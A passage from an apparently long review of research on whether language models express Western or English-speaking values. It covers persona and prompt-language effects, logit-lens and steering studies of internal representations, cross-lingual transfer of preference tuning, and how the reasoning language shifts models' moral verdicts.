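| Local language, nationality named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, nationality named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Naming the nationality helped more than changing the language on every measure. Doing both was worse than naming the nationality in English on the first two measures and about the same on the third. This counts against the idea that each language gives access to its speakers' values, since an English sentence about Turks brought out Turkish differences at least as well as Turkish did. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suggest that a model can use its knowledge of how cultures compare more easily in English. They cite an earlier study by Cao and colleagues that found the reverse for an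 older version of ChatGPT, so the advantage of English may depend on the model.

What models learn about other countries from English text may reflect an outsider's view. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as a quality children should learn, the lowest share in the sample. The models chose it 51% of the time in Japanese and 73% of the time when told in English to answer as a Japanese person. The English prompt moved them further from Japanese opinion and closer to a stereotype. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

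Framing also failed to overcome the default for some countries. When the models were told in English to answer as an Indian, their answers still correlated at 0.72 with those of Americans and 0.20 with those of Indians. When they were told to answer as an Arab, their answers moved well away from Western opinion but were closer to those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than to those of Egyptians (0.48), although the Egyptian figure again rests on fewer questions.

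### Models built in China

If the shared values came from American companies, models from Chinese companies should express different ones. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested this with Hofstede's survey, using two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI. They asked in English and in Chinese, with an American framing, a Chinese framing or none, and collected 20 complete questionnaires for each of the six combinations. Their measure of distance adds up the gaps between a model's score and a country's on the six dimensions:

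distance = sum over the six dimensions of |model's score − country's score|

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its answers. In the study, a total distance of 90 or less from a country counts as strong alignment with it. In English without a framing, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 from the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25, almost the same as GPT-5 at 76.75. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations, including Chinese prompts with a Chinese framing. The only model strongly aligned with China was American: GPT-4.1, at a distance of 89.25 in Chinese. GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States even in English, though not very close to either.

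These numbers are weaker evidence of closeness to the United States than they appear. Luther and Brown chose the constants in Hofstede's formulas so that the midpoint of their results was about 50, and American scores are nearer to 50 than Chinese ones. Using the country scores in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, a model that scored 50 on every dimension would be at a distance of 109 from the United States and 159 from China, so it would look somewhat American without leaning in any direction. Luther and Brown also set the randomness of the models' word choice very high, which may have pushed answers towards the middle, and asked what "the average person" feels rather than what the model itself feels.

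Comparisons between prompts are somewhat safer because the same constants apply to every prompt, and they are consistent with Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's results. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China by 15.2%, while adding a Chinese framing to the English prompt reduced it by 29.8%. A Chinese prompt with a Chinese framing reduced the distance less than an English prompt with that framing.

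Other researchers have found clear differences between Chinese and Western models on other subjects. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral judgments in the descriptions. The judgments varied with the region a model came from and, for the same model, with the language used. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models split into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

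The split among American models is more informative than a difference between Chinese and American models, which could come from the larger share of Chinese text in Chinese models. American companies train on much the same web text, so a difference between their models suggests that decisions made during training caused it, though it does not show that anyone intended the outcome.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn contrast their results with these, because neither the Chinese models nor the French one stood out in their survey. The two findings are compatible if different developers' models differ over politicians and states but not over divorce. In Lim and Röttger's experiment, Chinese models' output was more hostile to the United States, which fits that reading. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models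 consistently put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. That result is harder to fit with this reading, but models could differ in that emphasis and still all be closer to Germans than to Egyptians on sexual morality. Researchers would have to give the same models both tests to find out.

### Mentioning Japan and sharing Japanese values

A model can also seem to favour a culture because of the examples it chooses. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions that don't specify a place, such as which values shape family life in a region. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages and told the models to choose the place themselves. They then extracted the countries from the answers with another model, which was right 98% of the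 time in a check of 264 answers.

Models mostly referred to countries where the prompt language is official. The share of such references ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, Japan was mentioned most by five models and tied with the United States for a sixth. In English alone, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in reply to 10,560 questions. Japan was less prominent in answers about politics and history.

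These results concern which country a model mentions, not which values it expresses. A model can pick Japan to illustrate family life, describe duty to one's parents accurately, and still rate divorce much as a German would. It may choose Japan only because Japan is a vivid and uncontroversial example. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, the models greatly overestimated the Japanese emphasis on hard work, so a model that tends to mention Japan does not necessarily know what Japanese people value.

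Local examples can mislead in the same way. In Hindi, about 70% of the references in the Japan study were to countries where Hindi is official, while the models' answers in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study correlated at only 0.25 with Indian opinion. The two studies used different models and questions, but a Hindi speaker could easily receive an answer full of Indian details but with judgments closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion.

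Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which the preference for a few countries appears. They compared pretrained models with their tuned versions, in English only, and scored how evenly each model mentioned different countries, with 1 meaning equally often. The score for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.79 to 0.65 after tuning. For OLMo 2 7B, whose developers also released the intermediate version, it fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised finetuning and was 0.64 after the rest of the tuning. The paper reports a fall for every model, although its figures show a tiny rise for Gemma 2 9B. The preference for Japan and the United States therefore seems to come more from the example answers used in supervised finetuning than from ratings. These results don't show whether moral judgments appear at the same stage.

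### English text, the makers or the raters

Three explanations for the shared core remain, and each predicts something different. The values could come from the English text in pretraining, from the makers' rules and example answers, or from the people who rate answers for preference tuning.

| Explanation | When the values should appear | What should change them | Whose views they should resemble |
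|---|---|---|---|
| English text | In pretraining | A different mix of languages, with the same tuning | People who write a lot in English |
| Makers' choices | In tuning | Different rules or example answers, with the same text and raters | Possibly nobody's, if the rules aim at inoffensive answers |
| Raters' views | In preference tuning | Different raters, with the same text and rules | The raters, including their age and education |

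Western-looking answers from Chinese models are evidence against explaining the values by the developer's nationality, but they are consistent with all three explanations. Takase and Honda estimate that most of the pretraining text for Alibaba's Qwen 3 is also English, so it could have the same effect as in an American model. Chinese and American companies could also make similar choices, since both sell a polite assistant to customers with differing opinions. A developer that uses another company's model to write example answers may also import that company's choices and its raters' views.

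The models' values could still come from English text even if they fit the American public poorly. The people who write most of that text are not a representative sample of Americans and may care more about the environment. Training can then exaggerate their majority view. If 70% of the relevant text favours one answer, a model that always gives the most likely answer will give that one every time. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite other researchers who call this "flattening". It could turn a modest majority for environmental protection into the 98% that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found, but a majority among raters could also produce that result.

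Some evidence suggests that the raters are a source of these values. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe a study in which Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with American opinion polls. The models that developers had tuned on human ratings matched the general public least well. The models were worst at representing people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, groups that probably include few paid raters. But the companies that hired the raters also wrote their instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the raters' influence from the companies'. Separating them is harder still when a program rates the answers according to the developer's principles, as with Apertus.

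*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and a co-author, 2026) traces bias in models' opinions about states to training after pretraining and finds that the prompt language amplifies it. These findings may not apply to opinions about divorce or abortion, on which companies have less reason to take a position.

It is hard to separate the effects of training text and tuning by testing a model before and after tuning, because a pretrained model often cannot answer survey questions sensibly. In Labat and colleagues' experiment, some untuned models chose answers mostly by the position of the options. A Western outlook that appears only after tuning could therefore have been present earlier without the questionnaire detecting it. Separating the influence of developers from that of raters is simpler in principle. A developer would tune two copies of one model under the same rules, with raters in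 Cairo for one and in California for the other, and compare the copies' answers in Arabic and English.

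## How training dominated by English could spread values to other languages

English text and English-speaking raters can influence a model's answers in Arabic only if what the model learns in one language carries over to others. This could happen in two ways. A model may handle all its languages through shared internal representations that lie close to English, and tuning on English examples may change parameters that the model uses for every language. Researchers study the first by examining a model's internal representations, and the second by tuning a model on English examples and checking its answers in other languages.

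### Reading the layers of a model

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, usually several dozen. At each layer it has a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. After the last layer it multiplies the hidden state by a large table, the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens is a technique that applies this final step too early, to the hidden state of a layer in the middle:

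token probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l*, norm rescales it, the unembedding matrix *W* converts the result into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The computation inside the layers is different from the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

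Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the logit lens to decode the intermediate layers of four open models as they wrote Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, earlier layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not first decode to English.

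The researchers then had each model generate 720 sentences and counted the words whose English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the share was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret, because a word such as "water" could be either Dutch or English. Schut and colleagues list 23 training languages for Aya and only English for Gemma, so training on more languages seems to weaken the English stage. It can't be the only factor, since Mixtral used English more than Llama even in French and German, though both models were trained on plenty of text in those languages.

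### Steering with English words

English words in a middle layer might be a by-product with no effect on what the model writes. To test this, Schut and colleagues used steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting words or topics:

*v* = *h*(love) − *h*(hate)

The researcher adds it to the hidden state while the model is writing:

new *h* = *h* + γ × *v*

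The number γ sets the strength of the push. If the vector captures something the model uses, the text should now be more about love.

Schut and colleagues wrote example sentences for 72 target words, such as "animal", in English and four other languages. They calculated steering vectors from the sentences in each language and tried them on prompts in all five. An attempt succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and did not turn into nonsense or repetition. English vectors generally worked better than the others, including those from the language the model was writing in. The researchers conclude that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English.

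This is good evidence that the English-like representations affect the choice of content words. But English vectors might work better simply because the model represents English sentences more precisely, so the difference between two words is less noisy. The experiment also didn't test judgments. It showed that a vector for "animal" can make a Dutch sentence mention an animal, but not whether the model would describe eating animals as acceptable.

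### English or a shared set of concepts

A competing interpretation is that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language. The logit lens must express every hidden state as a token, and in a model trained mostly on English the nearest token is often English. Wendler and colleagues had described Llama 2 in roughly this way in 2024, as using a concept space closer to English than to the language of the prompt.

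*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tested the idea with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In one experiment, the researchers took hidden states from a prompt for translating a German word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from French into Chinese. Such experiments suggest that a model represents the concept and the output language at least partly separately. Some of Schut and colleagues' own results also fit this reading. In tests such as mixing the English and Dutch hidden states for "the capital of Canada", the answer generally stayed correct while its language changed.

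Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, varying the English share from 20% to 90%. They then trained a transcoder, a second network that breaks down a model's computation into many features, each of which responds to something more specific than a whole layer does. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all.

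The scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern appeared at every share of English tested, and also in a model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, so a shared middle stage does not require English. However, as the English share rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84%.

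These results make the two readings look more compatible. Models seem to develop a shared stage of processing whatever their languages, and a large share of English in the training data shifts that stage towards English. Another language can have the same effect. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes earlier work in which LLM-jp, a model trained on Japanese and English, leaned towards Japanese internally. However, Harrasse and colleagues' main models had only about 178 million parameters, and the Llama model in which they found the same pattern was still small, with a billion.

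### How much of the English comes from the instrument

How much English researchers find also depends on their method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared three methods on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The plain logit lens found the most English. A tuned lens, which is trained to convert each layer's hidden state to the last layer's format, found more of the language the task required. So did a statistical method that matches each hidden state to the language whose typical states it most resembles.

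Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so the comparison can't show which method is right. The tuned lens may hide an English stage by pushing every layer towards the final output. But the methods disagree, so a figure such as 71% for Gemma 2 depends partly on the use of the logit lens.

Even an English signal inside a model may carry no content. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, collected sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the layer 16 state from a successful translation into English often switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The copied state at that layer therefore carried information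 about the output language but no measurable information about what to write.

The content became available one layer later. In a reading test with four options, copying the state from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen 3.5 9B and, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 8B. They examined only the last position in the prompt, so the content could have been present earlier elsewhere in the model. Still, an English word in a middle layer may partly reflect a default output language, and it would then be weak evidence of where the content came from.

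### From English words to English speakers' judgments

Using English-like representations would not by itself give a model English speakers' values, just as taking notes in English does not give an interpreter their opinions. The model's judgments would also have to be linked to those representations, which could happen in at least two ways.

A model might interpret a word in another language through the nearest English concept, which could bring the wrong associations. The Turkish word *namus*, for example, refers to honour in a largely sexual sense. If a model represents it much like the English "honour", it may treat a question about *namus* as one about integrity or reputation. Alternatively, the model might represent a concept correctly but attach a judgment learned mostly from English text. It would then understand the Turkish word for divorce but still judge divorce as English-language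 writers do.

It is also possible that the shared stage contains no value judgment, and that later layers add one learned from text in each language. In that case, nearly every content word could pass through English without affecting the model's values.

The closest evidence from inside models concerns stereotypes. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the individual units, or neurons, that make a model more likely to give a stereotyped answer. They gave three models sentences with a gap, such as one about who is always too sensitive, and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and, for each of four languages, kept the 500 that contributed most.

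The overlap in these neurons between any two languages ranged from 6.6% (Chinese and Filipino in OLMo 3) to 30.6% (English and Chinese in Llama 3.1). Gamboa and colleagues conclude that models encode bias largely separately in each language. The numbers are also compatible with considerable sharing, because two random sets of 500 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B would overlap by only about 0.1%. Most of the neurons were in the last layers, where models turn shared content into a particular language, so low overlap there doesn't rule out a common judgment in earlier layers. The Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, which may have reduced the overlap further.

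Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether the same internal feature has the same effect in different languages. They switched off features one at a time and measured the change in a bias score in English, Spanish and Dutch. Their measure of how much the effect varies was:

variation = standard deviation of the effect across languages ÷ average size of the effect

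A feature counted as language-agnostic if its variation across the three languages was below 0.5. For example, a feature that lowered the bias score by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 would have a variation of about 0.16 and pass. A feature that lowered it by 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20 would have the same average effect, 0.10, but a variation of about 0.75, so it would fail. Only 6% to 18% of the features passed, depending on the model and the method used to extract the features.

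This suggests that social associations are shared less than factual concepts seem to be. But the test may miss some shared features, because many had small effects, and random error alone can make very small effects look very different across three languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from outputs. Models produced stereotypes at different rates in English and Swahili, which the paper attributes to models building social concepts, such as "a refugee", from the text of each language. But one would also expect different outputs if models shared a concept across languages and distorted it when using it in Swahili.

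This evidence concerns stereotypes rather than moral judgments, so it doesn't settle whether English routing affects answers about divorce. A more direct experiment would use a model that rates divorce differently in two languages, say 7 in English and 4 in Turkish. Researchers could copy hidden states from the English run into the Turkish one, layer by layer, as Qian and Scherrer did with translations. If the Turkish rating rose to 7 at the layer where content first transfers, the judgment would be part of the shared content. If it stayed at 4 until the last few layers, the model would be adding the judgment later. Copying states from an unrelated English question would serve as a control.

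That would show where the judgment arises, but not whether English causes a poor match with Turkish opinion. To test that, researchers could remove the English component from the middle layers while the model answers in Turkish, and see whether its ratings move towards those of the Turkish public. They would also have to check that the model still writes fluent Turkish and gets facts right, because erratic answers from a damaged model can look like a change in values.

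### How preference tuning works

Tuning could spread values even if no English word ever appeared in a middle layer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method of preference tuning. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and an unchanged copy of the model as a reference. Each answer has an implicit reward:

reward = β × log(probability in the tuned model ÷ probability in the reference model)

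The reward is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both rewards are 0, σ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the rewards is then log 4, or about 1.39, so σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

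These formulas don't refer to any language. Even if all the pairs are in English, training on them changes parameters that the model also uses for Italian. Experiments are needed to determine whether its Italian answers change too.

### English manifestos and five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ran such an experiment with political opinions. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. Models had to agree or disagree with each statement in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers first checked whether 15 models answered consistently when the wording of the prompt changed. Only six passed at least half of the checks on average, among them Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

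These six models leaned left on most issues and gave similar answers in all five languages. No language differed significantly from English on the overall left-right scale. Answers did differ on some single issues. For example, support for environmental protection was higher in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Answers varied much more between models than between languages.

Similar answers across languages could mean that opinions transfer between languages, or that the model has a separate set of opinions for each language and the sets happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues changed the opinions in English only. If each language had its own set, the answers in the other four should not have changed.

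The researchers took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from party manifestos originally written in English. They turned each statement into two requests to agree or disagree, with the answer options in a different order, which made 20,000 examples. To move a model to the left, they marked agreement with left-leaning statements and disagreement with right-leaning ones as the preferred answers, then applied DPO. To move it to the right, they did the reverse. They tuned Phi-3.5 (3B) and Llama 3.1 8B this way.

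The answers shifted in all five languages, by similar amounts. They shifted further right than left because both models had less room to move left. After tuning, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages on any issue. Llama 3.1 showed one, on the welfare state, after tuning to the right.

Because the researchers changed only the English data, this is strong evidence that opinions learned in English can carry over to other languages. However, the test used the same question formats as the tuning, so the models might only have learned which answers to choose. To check this, the researchers had the models write opinionated summaries on topics such as privatization, and another model rated the texts. Almost all of the texts still leaned left, but those from the models tuned to the right generally leaned left the least.

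The experiment does not show that English has a special role, because it had no version with German or Italian manifestos, which might have shifted English answers just as much. Favourable answers about China also spread to other languages after added pretraining on Chinese state media, so English is not the only possible source.

All five languages are also Western European. They have plenty of text online, and their publics differ less from one another than from those of Egypt or India. Most of the models were small, and the two the researchers tuned were among the smallest. Weeber and colleagues expect languages with less training text to follow English at least as closely, but they did not test this. Other research they cite has mixed results. Neplenbroek and colleagues reduced social bias in several languages by tuning models in English and found no systematic difference between Western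 and non-Western languages. Choenni and colleagues tuned models on Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian text and found that the resulting changes in cultural values varied between languages.

A uniform shift also leaves differences between languages intact. In the earlier example about marrying against one's parents' wishes, English speakers averaged 7 and Arabic speakers 2, while one model answered 7.0 in English and 6.5 in Arabic. If tuning on English examples lowers both answers by 2 points, they become 5.0 and 4.5. The retained difference is still 0.1, but the model's distance from English speakers grows from 0 to 2, and its distance from Arabic speakers falls from 4.5 to 2.5. Such tuning can move a model closer to one group of speakers or another, but it can't by itself make the model's answers differ more between languages.

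Bayazit and colleagues found little difference between the internal representations of pretrained models and those of their instruction-tuned versions, although they had expected tuning in English to make the representations more English. This is only indirect evidence about values, because the tuned models had not necessarily changed their opinions. Still, it suggests that the Englishness of a model's representations is a poor guide to how far tuning has spread values from English to other languages.

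### Using English preferences to judge other languages

In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, transfer was something to detect. Other researchers try to bring it about, because collecting human preferences in many languages is expensive. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used a Llama 3 model tuned with DPO on English preferences to judge its own answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. The procedure has four steps:

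1. The researchers translate 3,000 English prompts into each language.
2. The model writes ten answers to each translated prompt.
3. The model's implicit reward gives each answer a score, with a deduction for length.
4. The best and worst answers form a new pair for further DPO training, and the cycle starts again.

The important detail is in the scoring. To score a Russian answer, the researchers replace the Russian prompt with the English original and an instruction to reply in Russian:

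score = β × log(probability of the Russian answer in the tuned model ÷ its probability in the reference model) − α × length

Both probabilities are for the Russian answer given the English prompt. In this way, the model applies its preferences to prompts in the language it learned them in.

To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs of answers per language. It agreed with the method's choice in 61% to 69% of the non-English pairs, compared with 54% to 57% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer. Agreement was only 46% to 48%, no better than chance, when the answers were first translated into English. After two rounds of training, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Part of this gain came from longer answers, and correcting for length reduced it to a rise from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run, the uncorrected win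 rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines English and translated preferences in a single ranking. For a prompt in Korean, the preferred Korean answer ranks first, followed by the preferred English answer, the rejected Korean one and the rejected English one. The Korean answers are translations that keep the preference labels of the English originals, so the training data cannot reflect cases where Korean speakers would have chosen the other answer. The method improved results in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. In Swahili, the tuned Llama 3 model beat its untuned version in 62% of comparisons, compared with 47% for a version trained with ordinary DPO.

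For many requests, this transfer is probably harmless and useful. A Swahili speaker who wants help with a spreadsheet presumably values a correct and complete answer as much as an English speaker does. But the same procedure would pass on a preference for personal choice over duty to one's parents, if the English data contained one. These tests could not reveal whether that happened, because they measured general helpfulness and used other language models as judges. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work.

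Both teams took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection in which AI systems, not people, had rated the answers. The "English preferences" that spread to Bengali may therefore come from an earlier chatbot's ratings.

### Western content in other languages

Models might also acquire Western values without any transfer from English. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes CAMeL, a benchmark that compares how models treat Arab and Western entities, such as names and foods. Even models trained only on Arabic favoured the Western entities. The researchers who built CAMeL suspect that the sources of training data have a Western slant in every language. Arabic text that contains many Western names may well contain Western opinions, although a preference for Western names is not itself a moral judgment.

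*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) suggests that the apparent Western bias in models' answers may have more to do with the questionnaire than with the mix of training text. It tested AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, with the ten survey questions behind Tao and colleagues' cultural map, and found no move towards Arab values. This result is weak evidence against either route from English, because the questions were in English and AceGPT's answers did not yield a reliable position on the map.

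If the CAMeL result extends to opinions, adding Arabic text may not be enough to bring a model's opinions closer to those of Arabic speakers. A model trained on translated news and advice, for example, would learn Arabic along with the original writers' judgments.

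## Whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning changes the judgment

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models mostly reason in English or Chinese, whatever the prompt language. In two of the larger ones, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reasoning and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases. Someone who asks in Swahili may therefore get a Swahili answer that rests on English reasoning. Reasoning in English usually helps with mathematics, although *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models sometimes make mistakes when they translate the question into English.

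Reasoning in English about a moral question could also bring in English-language norms. A model might then give similar verdicts in many languages even if it had learned different norms from the text in each.

### Why matched languages cannot settle it

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model's response to a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been together for six months. The model condemned the parents when it read the dilemma and reasoned in English, but supported them when it did both in Chinese.

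The Chinese wording may have made the parents look better, or the model may have applied different norms when it reasoned in Chinese. The question and the reasoning changed language together, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Much earlier work has the same limitation. Farid and colleagues, for example, wrote each prompt in the target language and also had the model reason in that language.

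Li and colleagues added the two mixed conditions, for which the explanations predict different verdicts.

| Language of the dilemma | Reasoning language | Verdict if the dilemma's language decides | Verdict if the reasoning language decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | condemns | condemns |
| English | Chinese | condemns | supports |
| Chinese | English | supports | condemns |
| Chinese | Chinese | supports | supports |

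The model's verdicts matched the last column. It condemned the parents whenever it reasoned in English, even about the Chinese version.

### Nine models in four conditions

The researchers used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark that were rewritten in the same first-person style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models completed all four conditions. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

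The outcome is the share of dilemmas in which a model says the narrator acted wrongly. From this share, Li and colleagues calculate two effects:

reasoning-language effect = average over the two dilemma languages of |share with Chinese reasoning − share with English reasoning|

prompt-language effect = average over the two reasoning languages of |share with Chinese dilemmas − share with English dilemmas|

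For example, Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, blamed the narrator in 54.9% of the English Reddit dilemmas when it reasoned in English and 33.7% when it reasoned in Chinese. On the Chinese translations, the shares were 57.4% and 30.9%. Changing the reasoning language therefore shifted the share by 21.2 points on the English prompts and 26.5 on the Chinese ones, for an average reasoning-language effect of about 24 points. Changing the prompt language shifted it by 2.5 points when Ernie reasoned in English and 2.8 when it reasoned in Chinese, for an average prompt-language effect of less than 3 points.

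Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the prompt language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient.

However, the paper's numbers don't all agree. Applying its formulas to the shares it prints for the Reddit dilemmas gives an effect of 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the question language. Some of the printed shares are probably wrong, because Grok's share supposedly moved by about 19 points when only the reasoning language changed, yet the paper reports that this altered only 12% of Grok's verdicts. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, but the two-to-one ratio is less certain.

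### Leniency or different values

Changing the language of the dilemma alters about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing either one alone altered about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language altered 16% and changing the reasoning language altered 13%.

The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas, and switching the reasoning language changes 12 verdicts from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 6 the other way. The share of "wrong" verdicts then falls by 6 points. If translating the question also changes 18 verdicts, but 10 one way and 8 the other, the share moves by only 2 points. In the experiment, about 68% of the verdicts that changed with the reasoning language went from "wrong" to "not wrong".

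So a person asking about a single dilemma may get a different answer depending on the language of the question or the language of the reasoning. Some of these differences may be ordinary instability, since each model judged only one wording of each dilemma in each language, but instability is a poor explanation for a consistent shift towards leniency.

A model can become more lenient without changing its moral priorities. To test whether this had happened, Li and colleagues had five models score every dilemma on moral foundations such as care and loyalty, then estimated how strongly each foundation predicted a model's verdicts. The ranking of the foundations hardly changed between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88. The reasoning language mainly affected the models' overall tendency to blame. The paternity-test case, in which the model's emphasis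 shifted from equality to loyalty, is therefore atypical.

The leniency also did not bring the models closer to Chinese judgments. In the Chinese benchmark, the narrator is labeled at fault in 50% of the dilemmas, although that figure may partly reflect how the researchers selected and rewrote them. The nine models blamed the narrator in an average of 33% of dilemmas in the all-English condition and 30% in the all-Chinese one, so on this measure they were slightly further from the Chinese labels when working in Chinese.

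### A native speaker or just a language

The most serious objection is that the instruction to the models was close to a cultural framing. Li and colleagues told each model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who "thinks exclusively" in that language. Naming a nationality can change a model's answers more than switching the prompt language does.

One test of this, with 30 dilemmas and three models, added a version that asked the model to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards it would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. Some differences remained, but the test is tiny, and the drops for Qwen and Claude seem to amount to one verdict each.

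Ernie's results support the objection. When told to be an English speaker who thinks in English, it never reasoned in English about the Chinese versions of the Chinese-origin dilemmas, yet it blamed the narrator in 43.6% of them, compared with 31.5% under the Chinese instruction. The instruction must have affected its verdicts through something other than the language of its reasoning. Among the six models that followed the English instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning-language effect was 5.2 points and the prompt-language effect was 3.5. These are fairer estimates than 7.2 and 3.5.

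Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told the model only which language to reason in, without giving it the role of a native speaker. In a board game, the model advises a nuclear-armed country that is already winning against an opponent that cannot retaliate. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch, in 30 runs per condition.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
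|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By Li and colleagues' formulas, the reasoning language moved the launch rate by about 65 percentage points and the prompt language by about 22. This is good evidence that the reasoning language can matter without a persona. But even the plain instruction to reason in English affected the launch rate. With the English prompt, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs without that instruction and 93% with it.

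The result also may not generalize. Touchent ran this four-way test on only one model and one scenario, and in the main experiment five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the prompt language. One explanation he offers is that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. That can't be the full explanation, because French prompts also reduced Sonnet's launches in this scenario to zero.

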